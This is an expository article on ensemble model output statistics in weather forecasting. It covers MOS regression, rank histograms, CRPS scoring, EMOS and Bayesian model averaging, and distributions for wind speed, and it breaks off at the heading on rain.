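# Ensemble Model Output Statistics: Correcting Weather Forecasts for One Variable and for Several Together

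## Weather ensembles and their errors, up to 2004

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is a regression method that turns a set of weather model runs, called an ensemble, into a probability distribution for a future quantity, such as the temperature at an airport at noon the day after tomorrow. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues introduced it in 2005, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, for one variable at one place and time. Much of the research since then has dealt with forecasts for several variables or places at once. EMOS grew out of correcting model output by regression, which US forecasters began in the late 1960s, and running a model many times over, which weather services took up in the 1990s. Regression gave forecasts with little bias and an error bar of constant width, while the error bar from an ensemble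 changed from day to day but was usually too narrow.

### Numerical models and model output statistics

A numerical weather model is a computer program that steps the state of the atmosphere forward in time. Pu and Kalnay (2018), in *Numerical Weather Prediction Basics*, reduce its core to seven equations in seven unknowns: the three wind components, pressure, temperature, density and water vapour. The equations are Newton's second law (once for each wind component), the conservation of mass, energy and water, and the gas law.

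Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so the program works on a grid of points at fixed spacing and advances the values at every point in short time steps. The calculation becomes unstable if air or a wave crosses more than about one grid interval per step. On a 10 km grid with motions of 100 metres per second, the steps must therefore be 100 seconds or less. The program represents processes smaller than the grid spacing, such as single clouds, only through approximate formulas. The starting values, or initial conditions, come from data assimilation, which blends recent observations with an earlier short forecast.

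A forecast's lead time is the time between when it is issued and the moment it is for. A forecast issued at noon on Monday for noon on Wednesday has a lead time of 48 hours. Forecasters check forecasts against measurements from stations, which are fixed sites with instruments. Stations rarely sit on a grid point, and interpolating from the nearest points only partly solves this. Kalnay explains in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts* that models have biases, represent the real terrain crudely, and may miss local influences. Some quantities that people want, such as visibility, are not in the model output.

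In 1972 Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry of the US National Weather Service published the standard remedy, model output statistics (MOS). One collects past model forecasts together with the observations that followed, and fits a linear regression of the observations on the model output:

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

Here Y is the forecast for the station and the X's are predictors, mostly model variables but also recent observations or the time of year. The coefficients a₀, …, aₖ are those that minimize the mean squared error over the training sample. The technique was already in use by then. Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, dates the first operational product, rain probabilities for the eastern United States, to February 1969. In January 1972 a nationwide version replaced one that forecasters had drawn up by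 judgement.

Kalnay compares 24-hour temperature forecasts for eight US stations in July and August 1997. The raw model had a root-mean-square error of 5.36 K, and MOS reduced it to 2.29 K. MOS used more than ten predictors and several years of training data. Kalnay recommends at least several years of training forecasts from an unchanged model, which is awkward for weather services that keep improving theirs.

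Wind direction is an angle, which linear regression handles badly, so Glahn and Lowry's equations predicted the west–east and south–north components of the wind separately. Dallavalle reports that the wind speed computed from those two forecasts was too low on average, and the developers added a third equation for speed alone. Its forecast could differ from the speed computed from the two components.

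A regression also supplies a measure of its own error, and with it a simple probability forecast: a normal distribution centred on Y, with a variance taken from past errors. Glahn, Peroutka and colleagues, in *MOS Uncertainty Estimates in an Ensemble Framework*, wrote out that variance in 2009. For one predictor, a training sample of n cases and a new predictor value x, it is

Var = s² · [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²], with s² = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (n − 2)

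The factor s² is the average squared error over the training sample, so it is the same for every future day. Only the bracket can change, and it changes very little. With n = 200, the sample size that the early MOS developers thought sufficient for a station's wind equations, and a model forecast two standard deviations from its usual value, the bracket is 1 + 0.005 + 0.02 = 1.025, which widens the error bar by just over one per cent. Nothing in the formula depends on whether today's weather is easy or hard to predict. In their 2005 paper, Gneiting and colleagues call such an assessment of uncertainty "static".

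### Ensembles

Forecasters had long known that some forecasts stay good for many days and others fail within one. *Introduction to the special issue on “25 years of ensemble forecasting”* (Buizza, 2018) connects this experience to Edward Lorenz's work on chaos, in which very small errors in the initial conditions can grow rapidly. During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers looked for a way to tell, when issuing a forecast, how far to trust it. In principle, one could calculate how a probability distribution over states of the atmosphere evolves, but this is infeasible because current models have between a million and ten billion degrees of freedom.

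A weather service samples the possible forecasts by running its model several times from slightly different initial conditions, or with slightly different model physics, and looking at how far the results drift apart. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced its first ensemble on 24 November 1992, according to *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, 2013). According to ECMWF's history of the programme, the ensemble had 33 members on a grid of about 210 km and ran three times a week, forecasting up to ten days ahead. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) started running ensembles at about the same time, and the Canadian service started in 1995.

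The three centres differed in how they chose the perturbations. ECMWF computed the small disturbances that would grow fastest over a set period. NCEP bred its disturbances through a repeated cycle meant to mimic how errors build up in data assimilation. The Canadian centre simulated errors in the observations and also varied the model itself. By 2018 Buizza counted seven global medium-range ensembles with 15 to 51 members each. Ensembles were still in use in May 2026, when ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system and an AI system with its own ensemble on the same day (ECMWF, 2026).

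The forecast probability of an event is the fraction of ensemble members in which it occurs, so if 10 of 50 members have rain, the probability of rain is 20 per cent. For these probabilities to be right, the members and the observation must behave like random draws from the same distribution of possible outcomes.

### Bias, underdispersion and the rank histogram

This condition can be tested by sorting the m members from lowest to highest and noting where the observation falls among them. If the observation is drawn from the same distribution as the members, it is equally likely to fall in any of the m + 1 possible positions, or ranks. A histogram of the ranks over many forecasts should then be flat.

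Hamill and Colucci (1997), in *Verification of Eta-RSM Short-Range Ensemble Forecasts*, applied the test to a prototype US ensemble on 15 days between September 1995 and January 1996. The ensemble had 15 members, ten from one model and five from another, so each of the 16 ranks should have received about 6 per cent of the observations if the ensemble were reliable. The histograms were not flat, which Hamill and Colucci attributed largely to faults in the model and the initial conditions, not to bad observations. The sample was small, but later studies of other systems found similar results. Even so, the ensemble mean had similar or lower error than a single forecast on a much finer grid that took about the same amount of computing. Hamill and Colucci also obtained reliable rain probabilities by combining new ensemble forecasts with rank information from other cases. This was an early example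 of postprocessing, the statistical correction of model output using past forecasts and observations.

The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with the ensemble. If the members are too close together, the observation too often falls below or above all of them, so the two end columns grow and the histogram becomes U-shaped. Meteorologists call this underdispersion. If the members are too spread out (overdispersion), the histogram has a hump in the middle. If all members are systematically shifted to one side (bias), the histogram slopes, with observations piling up at one end.

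A U-shaped rank histogram does not prove that an ensemble is underdispersed. If an ensemble has the right spread but runs two degrees too warm in summer and two degrees too cold in winter, a histogram that pools the seasons will also fill up at both ends. It therefore makes sense to check for bias within seasons or weather types before concluding that the spread is too small.

By 2004 the literature described underdispersion as typical. Glahn and colleagues find this unsurprising, since many ensembles represented errors in the initial conditions but omitted model errors or treated them inadequately. Correcting each member's bias does not remove the underdispersion. Gneiting (2014) points out in *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* that if regression replaces each member with the average outcome given that member, the corrected ensemble must be underdispersed. An average of outcomes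 varies less than the outcomes themselves, so the corrected members vary less than the real weather does.

The ensemble spread was too small, but it was still related to the forecast error. Gneiting and colleagues examined University of Washington forecasts of sea level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000. The ensemble consisted of five runs of one regional model, each started from a different analysis of the atmosphere. The correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean was 0.33 for individual forecasts and 0.52 for daily averages over the region.

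A correlation of 0.33 between the ensemble variance S² and the squared forecast error is respectable, because even a perfect ensemble would score at most 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the errors were normal and S² were exactly the right error variance every day, the squared error of a single forecast would still vary randomly around S². Its variance would be 3·Var(S²) + 2·(mean of S²)², which gives the limit of 1/√3. Averaging over many stations removes some of this random variation, which fits the higher daily figure. The spread therefore carries information about forecast error that a correction by plain regression would discard.

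### Calibration, sharpness and scores

Gneiting and colleagues judged probability forecasts by the principle that they should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration, which has since become the usual principle in this field. Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so events with a forecast probability of 20 per cent should happen about 20 per cent of the time. The full probability distribution that the forecaster issues is called the predictive distribution. Sharpness is how concentrated this distribution is, and it does not depend on the observation.

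When a forecast is a continuous distribution, the probability integral transform (PIT) takes the place of the rank. If F(t) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be t or less, the PIT value is F(y), where y is the observation. For example, if the forecast gave a 28 per cent chance of a pressure at or below the one that occurred, the PIT value is 0.28. Calibrated forecasts give a flat histogram of PIT values, and a U, a hump or a slope means the same as in a rank histogram.

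A flat histogram is necessary for a good forecast but not sufficient. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each time, the computer drew a number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues that second distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both have flat PIT histograms, but the ideal forecaster's 90 per cent intervals average 3.29 units wide and the climatological forecaster's 4.65. A third forecaster, based on an example of Hamill's, picks at random among three wrong distributions, one too high, one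 too low and one too wide. This forecaster's histogram is also very nearly flat, because the errors cancel.

To rank such forecasters one needs a score that reacts to calibration and sharpness together. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative curve F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observation:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(t) − 1(t ≥ y)]² dt

The term 1(t ≥ y) equals 1 where t is at or above the observation and 0 elsewhere, and lower scores are better. An equivalent form is easier to use with an ensemble:

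CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over them. The first term is the average distance from forecast to observation, and the second reduces the penalty when the forecast has more spread. For three members at 10, 12 and 14 °C and an observation of 13 °C, the average distance to the observation is 5/3 °C, the average distance between two draws is 16/9 °C, and the CRPS is 5/3 − 8/9 ≈ 0.78 °C. A single forecast of 12 °C would score 1 °C, because the CRPS of a forecast without spread is its absolute error. For a normal distribution the integral has a closed form, which the EMOS regression uses.

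The logarithmic score, which some meteorologists call the ignorance score, looks only at the forecast density f at the point where the observation fell:

LogS(f, y) = −log f(y)

For a normal forecast with mean μ and variance σ², the logarithmic score of an observation y is ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The first term penalizes a σ that is too large, and the second penalizes one that is too small.

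Both scores are proper. A score is proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a distribution G gets the best expected score by issuing G. Counting how often the observation falls inside the forecast interval is not proper, because an absurdly wide interval always gets the best score. To prove that the CRPS is proper, let q be the true probability that the outcome is at most a threshold t, and let p be the forecast probability. The expected penalty at t is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q) and is smallest at p = q. The CRPS adds up these penalties over all thresholds, so the true distribution minimises the total.

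In the simulation, both scores distinguished forecasters that the histograms could not. The ideal forecaster had a CRPS of 0.56 and a logarithmic score of 1.41. Hamill's forecaster had scores of 0.61 and 1.52, and the climatological forecaster had scores of 0.78 and 1.75.

The logarithmic score penalizes large errors more heavily than the CRPS does. With the forecast spread held fixed, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it, so a few extreme cases can dominate an average logarithmic score. Gneiting and colleagues reported both scores in 2005 but preferred the CRPS for this reason. The CRPS can also be computed directly from a raw ensemble, meaning one straight from the weather model. The logarithmic score requires a density, which a raw ensemble lacks, so someone has to fit one to the members first.

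## The 2005 method: a normal distribution fitted to the ensemble mean and spread

EMOS keeps the regression of MOS but lets the error variance depend on the ensemble spread, with past forecast errors determining how strongly.

### The model

Let X₁, …, Xₘ be the members' forecasts of a quantity Y, such as the noon temperature at a station, and let S² be the variance of the members. The predictive distribution of Gneiting and colleagues is normal:

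Y ~ N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²)

The mean is a multiple regression on the members, which removes bias and gives more weight to members that add more information. The variance is a constant, c, plus d times the ensemble variance. If c is near 0 and d is near 1, the ensemble variance is already about right. If d is 0, the spread has no effect and the formula becomes a MOS regression with the members as predictors.

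Separate weights make sense only if member 1 is the same kind of forecast every day. That was true of the University of Washington ensemble, where each member started from a particular analysis. It is not true of ECMWF's ensemble, where member 7 today has nothing special in common with member 7 tomorrow. Statisticians call such members exchangeable. For them the regression uses only the ensemble mean X̄:

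Y ~ N(a + bX̄, c + dS²)

This version has four coefficients however many members there are. Wilks and Hamill, in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts* (2007), call it nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression because the error variance differs from case to case. Both that name and EMOS remain in use. In some ensembles, only some of the members are interchangeable. Baran, Horányi and Nemoda (2013), in *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods*, worked with a Hungarian ensemble of one unperturbed run and ten perturbed ones, and gave each group its own coefficient. Equal weights ignore real differences between members, and when Gneiting and colleagues imposed them on the Washington ensemble, its scores became up to 7 per cent worse.

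Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann had proposed nearly the same model in 2004, in *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration*. They wanted a simple method for companies that trade weather derivatives, contracts whose payout depends on the weather. Their normal distribution has mean α + βm and standard deviation γ + δs, where m and s are the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, so the spread enters through the standard deviation instead of the variance. They fitted it to 51-member ECMWF forecasts for London's Heathrow airport in 2002. The ratio of the calibrated spread to the ensemble's spread was about 4 at the shortest lead time, 2 a day later, and about 1.2 at longer lead times.

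The coefficient δ stayed above zero out to ten days, though only just at the end, so the spread contained a little information. The predictable day-to-day variation in uncertainty was 5 to 20 per cent of the average uncertainty, and Jewson and colleagues thought that some users could treat the uncertainty as constant. They fitted and assessed the model on the same year of data, so their results do not show how it would perform on new forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues added a test on new forecasts, separate weights for the members and a different way of fitting the coefficients.

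### Scoring and fitting

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and colleagues give the closed form of the CRPS as

CRPS = σ · { z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π }, with z = (y − μ)/σ

Here y is the observation, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the ensemble for tomorrow's temperature has mean 12 °C and variance 1, and the fitted coefficients are a = 0.5, b = 0.95, c = 1 and d = 1.5. The EMOS mean is 0.5 + 0.95 × 12 = 11.9 °C and the variance is 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5, so σ is 1.58 °C. If the temperature is 14 °C, then z is 1.33 and the CRPS is about 1.34 °C. A normal distribution with the ensemble's own mean and variance would have scored worse, at 1.45 °C, although its mean was slightly closer to the observed temperature. If the temperature had been 12 °C, the uncorrected forecast would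 have scored better, with 0.23 °C against 0.37 °C. The wider distribution gives a lower average CRPS only if errors of two degrees are common enough, which has to be judged from the training data.

To fit the coefficients for a given day, Gneiting and colleagues took the 40 most recent days with both forecasts and observations, pooling the stations of the whole region. They searched for the values of a, the b's, c and d that minimized the average CRPS over these cases, using a standard numerical routine, the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno algorithm. They moved the window forward and refitted each day. A variance cannot be negative, so they replaced d by the square of another number and searched over that number. The constant c also had to be non-negative, which caused no difficulty in practice. The routine may stop at a local minimum, but starting values from past experience usually gave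 good solutions.

A longer training window gives steadier estimates but adapts more slowly to changes of season and model. Gneiting and colleagues tried lengths from 19 to 62 days for sea level pressure. The errors fell sharply up to 30 days, stayed level until about 45, and then rose slowly.

Some fitted weights were negative. Taken literally, a negative weight means that the higher the pressure in that member, the lower the expected pressure, all else being equal. Negative weights typically arise because the members are so highly correlated that the regression can hardly separate their effects. Gneiting and colleagues therefore offered EMOS⁺, a variant with non-negative weights. It fits the ordinary model, sets any negative weights to zero, recomputes S² from the remaining members and refits until no weight is negative. The two versions forecast equally well, but a zero weight in EMOS⁺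 is easy to interpret because it means that the member added nothing useful to the others during the training period.

### A forecast for Hope Airport

Gneiting and colleagues illustrate the method with a 48-hour forecast of sea level pressure at Hope Airport, British Columbia, issued on 25 May 2000. The five ensemble members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. The range of a calibrated five-member ensemble contains the observation in four cases out of six, or 66.7 per cent. The 66.7 per cent EMOS interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, about a third as wide as the ensemble range, and the observation fell inside it.

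Three of the five members started from NCEP analyses, and their forecasts had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with one another. EMOS gave them weights of 0.38, −0.16 and 0.01. The other two members, which started from Canadian and US Navy analyses, received 0.36 and 0.29. EMOS⁺ kept only the best of the three NCEP members and gave it a weight of 0.31, with 0.31 for the Canadian member and 0.25 for the Navy member.

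The fitted variance coefficients were c = 5.74 and d = 0.00. The standard deviation of the forecast was therefore √5.74, or 2.4 millibars, and the 13-millibar disagreement among the members had no effect on the width of the interval. In the 40 training days, the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was only 0.11, against 0.33 over the whole half-year. The zero for d means only that this training window contained no evidence that the spread would help, not that the spread is useless in general.

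The fitted d was also negligible on most other days of the pressure test, so standard EMOS was usually in effect a regression with constant variance, re-estimated daily. The comparison did not include an ordinary regression of that kind, so it does not show how much the term dS² contributed. In EMOS⁺, d was mostly above zero, which led Gneiting and colleagues to suggest that near-duplicate members can mask the link between spread and error. The ECMWF slides *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets* conclude that there is no reason to use the slower iterative fit where spread and error are hardly related.

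### The Pacific Northwest test

The test covered 48-hour forecasts of sea level pressure and surface temperature over the northwestern United States and British Columbia. The Washington ensemble ran on 102 days between 12 January and 30 June 2000. Gneiting and colleagues used the first 63 days for training and the remaining 39, from 24 April onwards, for testing. They compared EMOS with the raw ensemble and with a bias-corrected ensemble, in which a separate regression corrected each member.

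| | RMSE of the mean | CRPS | Coverage of the 66.7% interval | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pressure (millibars)** | | | | |
| Raw ensemble | 2.73 | 1.61 | 53.9% | 3.93 |
| Bias-corrected ensemble | 2.69 | 1.66 | 40.7% | 2.77 |
| EMOS | 2.48 | 1.39 | 65.9% | 4.71 |
| **Temperature (K)** | | | | |
| Raw ensemble | 3.18 | 2.07 | 28.7% | 2.55 |
| Bias-corrected ensemble | 2.95 | 1.89 | 31.1% | 2.44 |
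| EMOS | 2.91 | 1.61 | 68.6% | 5.43 |

For pressure, Gneiting and colleagues reported a reduction in root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 7 to 9 per cent. Calculated from the rounded figures, the reduction is 9 per cent against the raw ensemble mean and 8 per cent against the bias-corrected mean. The CRPS was lower than that of the bias-corrected ensemble by 16 per cent for pressure and 15 per cent for temperature.

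For pressure, the bias-corrected ensemble had a worse CRPS than the raw one because the member-by-member regressions had narrowed it further. For temperature, the EMOS mean was only about 1 per cent more accurate than the bias-corrected mean, so nearly all of the improvement in CRPS came from the more realistic width of its distribution. EMOS also narrowed some forecasts, and its interval for pressure was narrower than the range of the raw ensemble in 28 per cent of cases.

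The test was short and covered only one spring, one region, one lead time and one small ensemble. Each day had about 160 pressure observations on average, but neighbouring stations share the same weather, so these are far from 160 independent checks. Gneiting and colleagues also chose the window length on the same 39 days used for the final scores. This probably improved EMOS's scores only a little, since any length between 30 and 45 days gave similar errors. These problems are unlikely to explain the 15 per cent gap in the CRPS, but the test could not show whether the same gap would appear in winter or ten days ahead.

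Wilks and Hamill ran a much longer test. Wilks had earlier compared several methods on a highly simplified model of the atmosphere in *Comparison of ensemble-MOS methods in the Lorenz '96 setting*. The three most promising were regression with spread-dependent errors; logistic regression, which predicts the probability of staying below a chosen threshold; and ensemble dressing, which puts a bell curve of fixed width around each member. Wilks and Hamill tried all three on reforecasts, which are runs of one unchanged model for past dates. They had 15 members for every day from 1979 to early 2005, and they forecast temperature at 19 US stations up to 14 days ahead.

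The length of the training record generally mattered more than the choice of method. Forecasts trained on 15 or 25 years of data were about as good as forecasts trained on one or two years with a lead time one day shorter. With 25 years, logistic regression was slightly better than EMOS overall for daily temperature, and EMOS was slightly better for extreme temperatures. With a single year, ordinary regression with constant variance scored better overall than EMOS, because one year was too little to estimate the effect of the spread reliably. Even with 25 years, the spread added little to some forecasts. For the average temperature six to ten days ahead, EMOS improved on long-run frequencies by 14.7 per cent and ordinary regression by 14.5 per cent.

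These results are only weak evidence against a 40-day window for 48-hour temperature forecasts. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts*, found that short-range temperature forecasts do not need large training sets, while precipitation forecasts and temperature forecasts at longer lead times benefit from them.

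### Minimum CRPS or maximum likelihood

Statisticians usually fit a model like this by maximum likelihood, choosing the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. For EMOS, this is the same as minimising the average logarithmic score over the training data. Gneiting and colleagues fitted their model by maximum likelihood and by minimising the CRPS, and preferred the CRPS.

The logarithmic score penalizes large errors more heavily than the CRPS does, so they have more effect on the fitted spread. If the mean of the distribution is fixed and σ is constant, the best σ for each score can be found by setting the derivative of the average score to zero. Let z be the forecast error divided by σ. For the logarithmic score, the average of z² must be 1, so σ² is the average squared error. For the CRPS, the average of φ(z) must be 1/(2√π), or about 0.282. Because φ(z) is practically zero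 for a very large error, the exact size of such an error has almost no effect on the CRPS fit.

If nine of ten past errors are 1 °C and the other is 5 °C, maximum likelihood gives a σ of 1.84 °C and minimum CRPS gives 1.44 °C. If the largest error were 10 °C instead, maximum likelihood would give 3.30 °C, while minimum CRPS would still give 1.44 °C.

In the Pacific Northwest test, the 66.7 per cent intervals for temperature contained 68.6 per cent of observations with CRPS fitting and 72.7 per cent with maximum likelihood, which gave intervals 9 per cent wider. For pressure, the coverages were 65.9 and 68.1 per cent, about equally close to the target. The temperature CRPS hardly differed, at 1.606 with one method and 1.615 with the other. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that maximum likelihood tends to produce distributions that are too wide, and many later studies in meteorology followed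 them in minimising the CRPS.

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) compared the two estimation methods again in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*. In theory, both methods approach the same true coefficients as the sample grows, if the assumed distribution is correct. If the two fits differ noticeably, the assumed distribution is probably wrong.

Gebetsberger and colleagues checked this on ECMWF forecasts for 11 stations in central Europe from 2011 to 2016, at lead times from 6 to 96 hours. With a normal distribution, neither fitting method gave calibrated forecasts. For 24-hour forecasts at an Alpine station, the PIT histogram, which should be flat if forecasts are calibrated, had a hump in the middle after maximum likelihood fitting. CRPS fitting improved the middle but added peaks near both ends, because its narrower intervals missed too many observations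 in the tails. They then replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, which has an extra parameter that allows heavier tails. The two fits became almost identical, and the histograms were nearly flat. Over all stations and lead times, Student's t had a lower CRPS than the normal distribution in 80 per cent of cases with CRPS fitting and in 86 per cent with maximum likelihood.

In a simulation with known coefficients, they drew the observations from a logistic distribution, which also has heavier tails than the normal. When they fitted a logistic distribution, both methods recovered the coefficients, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less between repetitions. When they wrongly assumed a normal distribution, maximum likelihood gave a larger spread than the other method.

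Gebetsberger and colleagues therefore recommend neither method, and advise looking for a better distribution when the two disagree. By that reasoning, the gap between 68.6 and 72.7 per cent coverage suggests that the 2005 temperature errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution allows. Fitting by CRPS got the coverage of the 66.7 per cent interval nearly right, but it could not make the normal distribution's tails heavier.

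### Bayesian model averaging

The same issue of *Monthly Weather Review* that carried the EMOS paper also carried its main rival. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, place a normal distribution around each bias-corrected member and add these up with weights:

p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + … + wₘgₘ(y), where gₖ is the density of N(aₖ + bₖXₖ, σ²)

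The weight wₖ is the probability, estimated from the training period, that member k is the best forecast in the ensemble. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. EMOS gives a single bell curve, while Bayesian model averaging (BMA) gives a mixture that can have several peaks.

Raftery and colleagues fit the mixture in stages, using a 25-day window. They first estimate aₖ and bₖ with a separate linear regression for each member. They then estimate the weights and σ by maximum likelihood with the expectation-maximization algorithm. Given the current weights, the algorithm computes the probability that each member was the best one in each past case. It then sets each weight to the average of that member's probabilities, re-estimates σ, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Finally, they adjust σ to minimise the CRPS.

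The mixture makes a difference when the members split into separate groups. For a 48-hour temperature forecast at Packwood, Washington, in June 2000, two members predicted about 284 K and the other three between 290 and 292 K. The BMA density had two peaks. The observation, 292.6 K, lay above every member but inside the 90 per cent interval. The mean of the mixture was about 288.4 K, between the two groups. A single normal distribution peaks at its mean, so an EMOS forecast with a similar mean would have peaked near there. Most BMA densities in the data, however, had a single peak.

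The variance of the mixture is the weighted variance of the corrected members plus σ². Raftery and colleagues use this formula to explain how an ensemble can be underdispersed even though its spread is related to its error, because the ensemble includes only the first term. The formula resembles c + dS², with σ² in place of c. However, BMA always counts the disagreement among the corrected members in full, while EMOS can scale it up or down, or drop it, as it did at Hope Airport. BMA can therefore widen an ensemble easily but has trouble narrowing one. In a simulation with members spread much too widely, its 66.7 per cent intervals contained 72 per cent of the outcomes.

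Both 2005 papers used the same ensemble and test period. The two methods performed almost equally on temperature, where BMA had a CRPS of 1.62 and an RMSE of 2.94 K, and EMOS had a CRPS of 1.61 and an RMSE of 2.91 K. The BMA interval had slightly better coverage, at 66.9 per cent against 68.6 per cent for EMOS. On pressure, EMOS had a clearly lower RMSE, at 2.48 millibars against 2.59 for BMA.

Jewson, in *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*, argued that BMA as applied gives a suboptimal mean and measure of uncertainty. One weakness of the mean is that BMA fits a separate regression to each member, which pulls that member towards the long-run average to allow for its random error. Averaging the members already cancels part of this error, so the combined forecast ends up too close to the long-run average. EMOS avoids this by estimating all its weights together, which may partly explain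 the difference in the pressure forecasts.

Baran and colleagues compared EMOS and BMA using 42-hour temperature forecasts for ten Hungarian cities from May 2012 to March 2013. EMOS had a CRPS of 1.069, about 1 per cent lower than the best BMA version at 1.082, while the raw ensemble scored 1.228. BMA was better calibrated. Its 83.3 per cent prediction interval contained 83.0 per cent of the observations, compared with 87.6 per cent for EMOS, and a statistical test rejected a flat PIT histogram for EMOS but not for BMA. Baran and colleagues judged BMA the better method overall.

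Weather services had practical reasons to prefer EMOS, which has fewer coefficients, usually takes less computing, and gives one distribution instead of a mixture of up to fifty. In his 2014 review for ECMWF, Gneiting recommended either method for correcting one variable at a time. ECMWF then tested several methods on its own forecasts and reported in 2015 that EMOS gave the best results for every weather variable in the trial.

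## Wind, rain and larger sets of predictors, 2006 onwards

A normal distribution suits temperature and sea level pressure, but it is symmetric and has no lower limit. Wind speed cannot fall below zero, and strong winds lie further above the average than weak ones lie below it. If the forecast for wind speed has a mean of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, a normal distribution puts 9 per cent of its probability on negative speeds. Rain is harder still, because many days have none, and a normal distribution gives a value of exactly zero no probability. Meteorologists therefore replaced the normal distribution but kept the EMOS regression, which they mostly still fitted by minimum CRPS.

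### Wind speed

Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2010), in *Probabilistic forecasts of wind speed*, cut the normal distribution off at zero. The result is a truncated normal distribution, with density

g(y) = (1/σ) · φ((y − μ)/σ) / Φ(μ/σ) for y ≥ 0, and 0 for y < 0

where μ = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ and σ² = c + dS², as before. The divisor Φ(μ/σ) is the share of the original normal distribution that lies above zero, and dividing by it brings the total probability back to 1. With μ = 2 and σ = 1.5 that share is 0.91, so the density of every positive speed rises by about 10 per cent and the mean moves up to 2.27 m/s. With μ = 10 the cut has practically no effect. The CRPS still has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ and p = Φ(μ/σ), it is

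CRPS = (σ/p²) · { z·p·[2Φ(z) + p − 2] + 2φ(z)·p − Φ(√2·μ/σ)/√π }

When p is close to 1, this becomes the formula for the normal distribution.

The truncated normal has no negative speeds, but its upper tail is as thin as that of the normal. Lerch (2016), in *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events*, notes that it often fails to represent the heavy right tail of wind observations. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2013), in *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, therefore tried the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which statisticians use for the largest value in a series of observations:

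G(y) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The shape parameter ξ controls how heavy the upper tail is. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir made μ a linear function of the members and σ a linear function of the ensemble mean, and used the same ξ for all forecasts. However, a GEV distribution can assign probability to values below zero. *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* (2020) corrects this by cutting the distribution off at zero, as Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting had done with the normal distribution.

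Baran and Lerch (2014), in *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, proposed the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wind speed is normal. Their regression predicts the mean m and the variance v of the wind speed itself, and two formulas convert these into the parameters of the logarithm:

σ² = log(1 + v/m²), μ = log m − σ²/2

For a mean of 8 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s, the log-normal distribution gives speeds above 16 m/s a probability of about 0.8 per cent, while the truncated normal gives them less than 0.1 per cent.

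Baran and Lerch also combined two distributions in one model, which uses the truncated normal when the ensemble median is below a threshold and the log-normal or the GEV when it is above. They compared the models on one year of forecasts from each of three ensembles. The Washington and ECMWF forecasts were for maximum wind speed, and the Hungarian ones were for wind speed at a given moment.

| Mean CRPS (m/s) | Washington, 8 members | ECMWF, 50 members | Hungary, 11 members |
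|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.353 | 1.263 | 0.803 |
| Truncated normal | 1.114 | 1.045 | 0.738 |
| Log-normal | 1.114 | 1.037 | 0.741 |
| GEV | 1.100 | 1.034 | 0.737 |
| Truncated normal and log-normal | 1.105 | 1.033 | 0.737 |
| Truncated normal and GEV | 1.105 | 1.033 | 0.735 |

The truncated normal improved on the raw ensemble by 8 to 18 per cent, and the best alternative added only about 1 per cent or less. The choice of distribution matters more for strong winds. Baran and Lerch computed a version of the CRPS that integrates only above a threshold. For ECMWF forecasts and a threshold of 15 m/s, the raw ensemble scored 0.043, the truncated normal 0.042 and both combined models 0.039. The truncated normal therefore barely improved on the raw ensemble for potentially damaging winds, where forecasts matter most. The GEV model gives some probability to negative wind speeds, but this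 was a small problem. In the Hungarian forecasts, where the problem was greatest, that probability averaged 0.33 per cent and reached at most 9.5 per cent.

Scheuerer and Möller (2015), in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid*, tested two more candidates, the gamma distribution and a truncated logistic distribution, which resembles the truncated normal but has heavier tails.

### Rain

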